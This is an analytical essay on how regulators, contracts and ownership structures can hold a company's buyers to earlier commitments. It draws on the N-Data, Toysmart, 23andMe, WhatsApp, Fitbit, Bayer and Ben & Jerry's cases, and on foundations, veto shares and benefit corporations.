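The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and accused N-Data of both kinds of unfairness. It did not charge N-Data with violating the main antitrust laws, and it could not easily treat the case as fraud, because nobody claimed that National had lied in 1994.

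To show an unfair method of competition, the majority argued that N-Data's conduct was coercive and harmed competition. The manufacturers had no practical alternative to NWay, so N-Data could base its price on what abandoning the standard would cost them, as well as on the value of the invention. The majority also feared that if patent owners could escape their promises by selling the patents, engineers setting future standards might avoid patented technology even when it was better. Honest companies' patents could also end up with buyers "less interested in honoring commitments than in exploiting industry lock-in". This is the selection effect, in which a buyer who plans to break a promise can often outbid one who plans to keep it.

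The charge of an unfair practice required a substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the conduct's benefits did not outweigh. The FTC borrowed its reasoning from a case against the pest-control company Orkin, which had promised customers lifetime service at a fixed annual fee and later raised the fee for more than 200,000 of them. In N-Data's case the consumers were mostly manufacturers, although people who bought computers might also have paid more.

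Contract law was little help to the manufacturers. Most had never dealt with National directly, and each could pass a higher royalty on to its customers instead of paying for a lawsuit. The FTC, however, could act for the whole industry.

The majority said that breaking an earlier commitment would violate Section 5 only if the promise had mattered to the choice of standard and the companies using the standard could not protect themselves.

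### The dissents and the remedy

Two of the five commissioners voted against the complaint. One of them, Deborah Platt Majoras, then the FTC's chairman, doubted that anyone had been hurt. No company had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after Vertical changed the terms, and by her account only one had paid materially more. The majority had counted several licences at much higher prices and stood by its staff's version of the facts.

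Majoras also pointed out that the IEEE had not objected in 2002. It asked Vertical for some changes to its letter, then posted it online beside National's. Other patent owners had revised their promises too. It was odd for the government to insist on a promise that the body receiving it seemed content to let go. This is a serious objection, but the manufacturers would have to pay, not the IEEE, and they had already designed their products around the standard.

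She worried more broadly that the theory had no clear limit. Companies often invest because of another company's promise, and every such promise creates a chance to exploit them later. She also thought the FTC should not use consumer protection law to help large computer makers that could afford their own lawyers.

William Kovacic, the other dissenter, noted that many states have laws modelled on the FTC Act and that some of them let private parties sue for triple damages. A theory the FTC meant for one unusual case might therefore spread through state courts. He also noted that N-Data had said it would not fight the case, which could tempt an agency to relax its standards. No court ever tested the theory, so the case is weak evidence of what judges would accept, though it shows what the FTC can attempt.

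Under the settlement, N-Data had to offer each company the original $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents. If a company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but it had to make a second offer of $35,000 at the same time. Only a company that turned down both offers faced an unlimited claim. The FTC (2008) approved the final order by three votes to one, with Kovacic, by then its chairman, voting no.

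### Promises about customers' data

The FTC has a simpler argument when a company promises to protect its customers' data, because the customers have already handed the data over and can't take it back if a new owner changes the rules.

Toysmart, an online toy shop controlled by Disney, had told customers it would never share their details with third parties. In 2000 it closed and advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued for deception, then agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only along with its whole website. The buyer would have had to be in a related business, follow the old privacy policy and get customers' consent for any new use of their data. Commissioner Orson Swindle objected that a promise never to share the data ruled out any sale. Many state attorneys general also opposed the deal. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the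 list destroyed.

The settlement shows how a regulator can keep a promise's purpose while changing its terms. Toysmart had promised its customers that no other company would get their data, but the FTC was willing to let another company have it if that company handled the data as Toysmart had promised to. In 2005, Congress added some protection to bankruptcy law by requiring courts to appoint an ombudsman to advise them on customers' privacy before they approve a sale of personal data that would violate the seller's privacy policy.

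The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. In its privacy policy, the company had warned that it might sell their data in a bankruptcy but promised that the policy would still apply afterwards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the officials overseeing the bankruptcy that any buyer should keep the company's promises. More than two dozen states went further and argued that 23andMe needed each customer's explicit consent to the sale.

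The drug company Regeneron won the auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million, and a judge approved that sale in June without requiring the consent the states wanted. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

A founder buying back her own company is little evidence of what a stranger would do, but Regeneron, an outside bidder, had also promised to follow the privacy policy. Because regulators and a court were watching, a bidder could not openly plan to break that promise and offer more for the company as a result. A rule that binds every bidder can therefore weaken the selection effect before the sale.

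### Two promises at WhatsApp

WhatsApp made one promise about its users' data and another about advertising. The FTC's letter before Facebook's 2014 purchase covered the data promise. It required users' affirmative consent to any material change in how the companies used data they already held.

The warning delayed a change but did not prevent it. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising and product suggestions. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that letting users opt out was not the same as getting their consent. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the change.

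In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the 2014 review of the WhatsApp merger, not for breaking a promise to users. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically.

WhatsApp had also promised not to carry advertising. Its founders had campaigned against ads for years, and when they announced the sale they told users to expect none. The FTC's letter was about personal data and did not protect this promise. Both founders had left by 2018. In June 2025 WhatsApp announced ads in its Updates tab, which is separate from private chats.

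The limits on sharing data with Facebook had the regulator's support, but they lasted little more than two years, while the promise about advertising lasted about eleven. One commercial explanation is that Facebook could use WhatsApp's data to earn money in its other services without putting anything new on users' screens, whereas advertisements inside WhatsApp risked driving people to a rival. Users still had a stronger legal complaint about their data, because a person who dislikes advertisements can avoid them by leaving the service, but leaving does not bring back information that WhatsApp has already passed on.

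### Conditions on a merger

A competition regulator can turn a buyer's promise into a binding condition of the purchase. When Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, it promised not to use Fitbit's health data for its ads. The European Commission worried that the data would strengthen Google's already powerful position in online advertising. It approved the purchase in December 2020, after Google made the promise a formal commitment for users in the European Economic Area.

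Google had to store the data separately from the data it used for advertising, and a trustee would check that it did. The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising for up to ten more. Australia's competition regulator rejected a similar offer the same month because it doubted that anyone could monitor and enforce it effectively. Google completed the purchase in January 2021 anyway, so its promise about the same devices became binding in Europe but not in Australia.

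The Justice Department went much further in the Bayer case. It alleged that the purchase of Monsanto would reduce competition in 17 product markets, and it made Bayer sell businesses worth $9 billion to BASF. In Canada, a separate settlement registered with the Competition Tribunal allowed a trustee to sell the assets with no minimum price if Bayer missed its deadline. These remedies were meant to keep a strong competitor in the market. The US judgment covers seeds, herbicides, patents and the staff who would move to BASF, but it does not require Bayer to keep Monsanto's pledge on sterile seed.

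The court could not easily have added the pledge. A judge reviewing an antitrust settlement considers whether the remedy reasonably addresses the harm the government alleged, not whether the government should have alleged something else. The Department of Justice's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2019) shows how narrow this review is. Several environmental groups warned that the merger would damage wildlife and human health, and the Sierra Club submitted more than 18,000 signatures. The department replied that the environmental impact of farm chemicals was beyond the scope of the case. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 8 February 2019, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bayer AG et al* (2018).

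A lawyer could perhaps have argued that sterile seed would hurt competition, since the seed farmers save competes with the seed they buy. But US seed contracts already banned replanting, and because no sterile seed was on sale, the department would have been asking a court to prevent a distant harm.

The department has since obtained another promise from Bayer to protect competition. In May 2026, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Secures Seed Tying and Loyalty Program Commitments from Bayer* announced that for seven years the company would keep certain terms out of its discount scheme for independent seed companies. Bayer had required these companies to meet sales targets for both corn and soybeans to earn discounts, and had offered incentives that could discourage them from licensing its rivals' technology. The announcement describes a commitment made during an investigation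 and mentions no court order, so a future owner might find the commitment easier to abandon than the 2018 judgment.

### Whose reliance counts

Regulators have the best chance of holding a buyer to a promise when they can point to people who gave something up because of it. For example, Ethernet manufacturers had built their products around a promised licence price, and 23andMe's customers had sent in their DNA. A merger regulator can also protect competitors and the customers who depend on competition, even if nobody relied on an earlier promise.

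Most restraint commitments protect people other than the company's customers. Monsanto's pledge mainly protected farmers who saved seed, many of whom had never bought anything from the company. Google's weapons pledge protected people who might be targeted or watched, and employees who did not want to help. The FTC could act against a company for deception if it secretly broke such a pledge while still using it to attract customers. But a company that openly withdraws the pledge is no longer deceiving anyone about what it will do next. Consumer protection law may therefore give a new owner a reason to delete an inherited promise rather than leave it on the website and ignore it.

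The FTC could have authority to act if Brandt broke Larkfield's ban and customers had depended on it. Suppose aid agencies bought Larkfield's drones and trained pilots to fly them because soldiers in war zones knew the drones were never armed. If Brandt then sold an armed version that looked the same, soldiers might start shooting at the unarmed ones too. The agencies would have lost money and safety in a way they could not have foreseen. Brandt would reply that the new drone benefited its military customers, and the FTC would have to weigh those benefits against the harm. That would be a harder case than N-Data, in which the higher royalties did not obviously benefit anyone but the patent owner.

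The agency would also have to be willing to bring the case. If one of the five commissioners had voted differently in January 2008, N-Data would have been free to ignore National's letter, just as Smith & Wesson was free to ignore its agreement under a new administration.

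## Can founders and sellers protect a commitment by contract or ownership structure?

A seller can write a commitment into the sale contract or structure the company's ownership so that no buyer ever gets the deciding votes. A contract is easier to arrange, but it offers little protection if the buyer controls everyone who could enforce it. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker, had an unusually detailed contract that gave an independent board real power for about 25 years. Then a new parent company changed the rules on who could sit on the board, and nearly all the directors left within weeks.

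### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022) submitted to a court with *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, set up a board of 11 for Ben & Jerry's: seven independent directors, two people chosen by an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, the chief executive and one Unilever appointee. The independent directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever had to remove an independent director if most of the others asked in writing, but under the agreement it "shall not otherwise remove" one.

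The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority of its members could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if they reasonably decided that this would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and had final authority over the annual business plan. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

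The agreement therefore protected a group of decision-makers, who could adopt restraint commitments as they saw fit, rather than a list of things Ben & Jerry's would never do. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the board resisted cheaper ingredients, kept a Vermont factory open and ruled out genetically modified ingredients. The foundation, the company's charity, is now suing the company's owners, so its brief gives only one side.

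Unilever also promised yearly donations, and the board decided how to divide them between the foundation and other causes:

annual donation = $1.1 million × (producer prices now ÷ producer prices in December 1999) × (gallons sold now ÷ gallons sold in 1999)

The sales ratio could never count as less than one. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, an average of about $2.8 million a year. But Unilever's promise to give the money to charity was unconditional for only ten years. After that, it could stop the payments if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

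Unilever accepted these terms to win the bidding. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever's lawyers designed the structure to make its offer stand out. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

### The refusal to sell in occupied territory

The board's most contentious restraint came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because of human rights concerns. Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, sued over the end of a 34-year relationship, and some investors sued Unilever too, according to Fortune (2022).

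Unilever resolved the problem by selling Zinger the rights to the brand there, which kept the ice cream on sale. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had "already closed". The agreement may have left a gap, because the board's veto over licensing covered actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, but Unilever had made this deal itself.

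The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to groups chosen by its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers. But the settlement did not undo the sale to Zinger, so the board lost the restraint.

### How a new parent emptied the board

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of blocking statements about the war in Gaza. Unilever's chief executive had said in February that the parent company took no position on the war but that the Ben & Jerry's board "sometimes" gave its views (Fortune, 2024). The directors later also accused Unilever of stopping them from criticizing Donald Trump and of pushing out Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. The foundation says a Unilever executive told Stever, "You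 need to fix your board." Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. It kept 19.9% of the shares, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum had told investors that the arrangements at Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within ten days it adopted new bylaws that limited directors to nine years, including years already served.

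The limit disqualified Mittal and two others. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by 23 January 2026 six of the eight members had left and the remaining two had links to the parent. The foundation points out in its brief that most of the departed directors had served less than nine years. Magnum also required directors to sign a new code of conduct. The foundation says the code gives the company control of their phones, but the clause it quotes covers only devices used for company business.

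Magnum says the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and ordinary good governance, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. It has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued both companies for defamation.

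The agreement set no maximum tenure, though term limits are common and a board that picks its own members could use some outside discipline. A ban on removing directors means little if the owner can disqualify them instead. benjerry1's newsletter *The Judge Ruled. Here's What It Actually Means*, which sides with the directors, reported that a judge thought in April that Magnum had probably breached the agreement but refused to stop a board meeting from going ahead without them. No court has given a final ruling on the point.

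### Who could sue

The 2000 agreement was signed by Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco, and a shell company created for the merger. Once the sale closed, Unilever owned both Ben & Jerry's and Conopco. If Unilever broke a promise, the company entitled to complain was Ben & Jerry's, whose chief executive Unilever appointed. The drafters saw part of this problem and listed outsiders who could enforce particular clauses, but not the clauses on the board's main powers.

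| Promise | Outsiders who could enforce it | After the August 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Not to remove independent directors | Any director in office just before the breach | Directors may challenge the new eligibility rules |
| The board's authority over mission and brand | Nobody | Dismissed |
| Consultation before replacing the chief executive | Nobody | Dismissed |
| Yearly donations | Nobody | Apparently dismissed |
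| Payments under the 2022 settlement | The directors, who were parties to it | Going ahead |

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors had argued that this reading made Unilever's promises worthless, since Unilever would have to sue itself. Castel accepted that the limits on suing were "in tension" with the board's authority but followed the text.

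The ruling is harsh on the directors, but the drafters clearly knew how to give outsiders a right to sue. They let two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, enforce the promises about jobs and staying in Vermont, and they required Conopco to pay the two men's reasonable legal fees. A similar sentence about the board's powers might have changed the result. It would have worked better naming an office instead of a person, because Morgan and Furman had to act jointly and both would eventually die.

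The lock on amendments had a similar flaw. Ben & Jerry's could not agree to a change unless a majority of the directors still serving from the 2000 board approved it. That group could only shrink, and the drafters provided no replacement for it.

The change of owner did not release anyone from the contract. Castel made Magnum the main defendant in Unilever's place, and the agreement binds the parties' "successors and assigns". The parent's control of appointments and money weakened the promises, and Unilever had that control for years before the separation.

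### Ben & Jerry's at the end of 2026

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. The directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, and a spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

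The Ben & Jerry's Foundation plans to suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court. It says the decision to cut its funding was made in April 2025, and Magnum told it to leave its office by July 2026, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. Both statements can be true if the money depends on conditions. According to the foundation, Magnum wanted to set term limits for trustees and restrict their criticism of the company. The 2000 agreement already barred trustees from disparaging Ben & Jerry's or its management, so the restriction on criticism had some basis.

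In October, the founders were discussing a plan with Pete Stavros of the investment firm KKR to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*. Magnum would have to agree to sell, and it has little commercial reason to. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the brand grew by more than 9% in the third quarter and that its revenue is over $1 billion. The change of owner doesn't seem to have driven customers away so far.

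Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on social causes, including support for refugees in Britain. But its chief executive, the Unilever veteran Jochanan Senf, told Brady that "the management team is running the business" and that Cohen has had no formal role for a long time. The parent company can tolerate a social mission because it chooses the person who decides what the mission requires.

### Why a diocese is a better counterparty

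In 2010, the private equity firm Cerberus bought Caritas Christi, a chain of six Catholic hospitals in Massachusetts. It agreed with the Archdiocese of Boston to keep the hospitals Catholic, so they would continue to follow the bishops' directives against abortion and sterilization. As at Ben & Jerry's, the sale contract included a commitment to restraint, but here a church backed it. Cerberus could not appoint the archbishop, set a term limit for the office or cut off the archdiocese's income.

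A bishop can also withdraw a hospital's recognition as Catholic. The bishop of Phoenix did so in December 2010, after St. Joseph's Hospital ended a pregnancy to save a woman's life. The hospital stayed open under the same management. The penalty therefore matters most to an owner who values the Catholic name, and a secular buyer may value it only while it attracts patients or donors.

The contract in Massachusetts also depended on the buyer's survival, because a covenant on how an owner runs a hospital can't supply the money to run it. Cerberus created a company called Steward to run the hospitals and had sold its stake by the time Steward went bankrupt in 2024 and Carney Hospital in Boston closed.

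### Keeping the votes off the market

Founders who expect a promise to be hard to enforce can keep the company's voting shares away from buyers. Control is then not for sale, so no buyer can outbid others by planning to drop the promise.

The oldest method is to give the votes to a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, holds about three-quarters of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but only about a quarter of the shares, so other investors share in the profits but can't take over. A foundation's charter sets out its purpose, and in many countries a public authority supervises the foundation. Foundation ownership doesn't by itself keep a company away from harmful products, since Carlsberg's foundation controls a brewer. A founder who wants to preserve a product ban therefore has to put the ban in the charter.

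Most research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where they are common. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. In 2021 Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that they performed better financially when the foundation's board kept some distance from the business. These findings suggest that foundations are patient owners, which should help protect a commitment that costs money in the short run. But founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, which could explain part of the longer survival. Neither study measured whether companies kept commitments such as refusing to make a product.

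A foundation that controls a company can also change course. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, but gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace the chair and most of the board of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Magnum had used the same power over appointments to weaken a mission. A foundation could use it to protect one, but that depends on who runs the foundation.

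Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, uses a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, put all the voting shares, 2% of the total, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to a non-profit group that spends the company's spare profits on the environment. Buying the non-voting shares, at any price, would give a buyer no say in what Patagonia sells. The family gave up the money it could have made by selling the company, which few owners will do. The structure is also too new to have been tested under trustees who never knew Chouinard.

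### Veto shares and benefit corporations

A founder gives up less with a veto share. Larkfield, the hypothetical drone maker, could issue one special share to a peace charity. The share would pay no dividend and would let the charity veto only a sale of the company or a change to its ban on armed drones. The other owners could keep the profits and run everything else. The German search engine Ecosia adopted a similar arrangement in 2018 to prevent its sale.

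The charity would have no financial reason to approve a sale unless a buyer such as Brandt offered it a donation. Larkfield's charter should therefore let someone else challenge a vote that the charity cast in return for a donation. The charity also has to stay solvent and interested for decades, though holding a single share costs little.

Where a founder puts a veto matters legally. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes a contract that required a company to get its founder's written approval for many actions while the founder and affiliates held at least 10% of the shares. A shareholder argued that three of these vetoes were invalid on their face. Delaware law gives a company's board the power to manage it, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster later recounted an earlier holding that terms that broke this rule on their face were "incurably void". A founder can get most of the same powers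 through a special class of shares under the company's charter. Delaware's legislature changed the law in 2024 to allow such contracts, but a right in the charter still looks safer because anyone who buys shares buys them subject to it.

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This helps most before a sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company that is selling control usually have to seek the best price, which favours a bidder who will drop a costly promise. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (August 2026) reported the first ruling that frees directors of public benefit corporations from this duty. Larkfield's directors could then choose a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the ban.

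Founders and sellers cannot hold a buyer to a commitment through benefit corporation status alone. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, so the customers or bystanders whom the benefit protects can't. A buyer who owns all the shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary corporation. The status works better alongside a veto share or a foundation than as a substitute for one.

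OpenAI combined several of these tools when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and the business's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained these terms in exchange for not opposing the plan. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them, and OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before significant changes in governance. But the public and OpenAI's employees gained no general right to sue, and at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI can also still loosen its usage policies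 without the attorneys general's permission, because the arrangement protects a broad mission rather than any particular ban.

### The founders who kept investors and wanted control after death

A founder who has sold shares to outsiders has less freedom to do any of this. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court heard a case about craigslist, a classified-ads site that charged for very few of its listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, held most of the shares. The auction company eBay had bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004 and later launched a competing site.

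Newmark and Buckmaster feared that eBay would buy their shares from their heirs and start charging for everything. In 2008 they adopted a "poison pill", a plan to issue many new shares at a low price if anyone outside the company built up a stake of 15% or more. This would make a takeover prohibitively expensive. They also offered shareholders extra shares in return for giving craigslist the first chance to buy their stock. eBay refused because the condition would have made its stake harder to sell, and its percentage of the company fell.

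Chancellor William Chandler cancelled both measures. He did not object to a community service, but Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen to run theirs as a for-profit corporation and had taken an investor's money. He wrote that directors of such a company must try to promote its value for shareholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Newmark and Buckmaster had not shown that their company's culture made it more valuable, so he would not let them use corporate defences to preserve that culture after their deaths.

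The ruling still let Newmark and Buckmaster give away most advertisements, since they had the votes. Chandler also left in place a change to the board's structure that made it harder for eBay to elect a director. They could also leave their own shares to a foundation or a trust, which would have prevented eBay from buying control while leaving its stake intact. Delaware did not yet have public benefit corporations in 2010. Founders who want to bind their successors are better off doing so before they take outside money, when they can't harm anyone else's interests.

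### The objection that the dead should not govern

All these structures face the objection Thomas Jefferson made to James Madison in 1789, that the earth belongs "to the living" and no generation should bind the next with its laws or debts. A founder who bans a product for ever claims to know better than people who will have evidence the founder lacked. Suppose Larkfield's founder writes the ban into a trust and dies, and 15 years later a neighbouring state invades. The army could defend the country's cities with armed drones, and Larkfield's engineers want to build them. The trustees must still refuse, even though the founder never imagined the war.

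A later owner has less reason to complain about an inherited commitment than a citizen born under old laws, because Brandt can read the ban before it bids, offer less to account for it, or buy another company. Unilever agreed to the independent board partly to win the auction, so it got something in return. This answers the owner's complaint but not that of the people under attack, who never agreed to the ban in exchange for anything.

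Ben & Jerry's shows that binding successors less tightly to the founder's wishes creates a different problem. The agreement let the social mission "evolve", and living board members made the decisions about the West Bank and Gaza in response to current events. Magnum complained that the board's members answered only to each other, which is closer to the opposite of Jefferson's complaint. A flexible rule can adapt where a fixed one can become outdated, but someone needs discretion to apply it, and the owner will want to choose that person.

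An expiry date limits both problems. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that laws should lapse after that. A term of that length would have ended the Ben & Jerry's agreement in 2019, two years before the West Bank decision. A fixed date can arrive before the danger has passed, and a buyer can wait for it. A better version would continue the ban after each term unless the owner persuades someone independent that it no longer serves its purpose.

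Independent review works like a court's power to modify a decree when circumstances change. Larkfield's trust could let a panel suspend the ban if the company proved that a war or a new law had changed the circumstances. But Brandt would have the same reason to capture the panel that Magnum had to reshape the Ben & Jerry's board. The founder should therefore give the panel its own money and let bodies outside the company choose its members. The charter should also state that a better offer for armed drones is not a change in circumstances.

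A contract can also let successors end a commitment by paying a stated price. Suppose Larkfield can end its ban by paying $15 million to a fund for civilian victims of war. If armed drones would add $10 million to its value, Brandt keeps the ban. If the invasion makes them worth $200 million, it pays. The founder's rule can then end without a lawsuit when the stakes are high. But Brandt would decide by how much armed drones are worth to it, not by whether building them is right, so it would pay just as readily to supply the invader. Inflation would also erode a fixed price. At 3% a year, $15 million loses half its value in about 24 years, so the contract should tie the price to inflation, as Unilever's formula for donations did, or to the value of the company.
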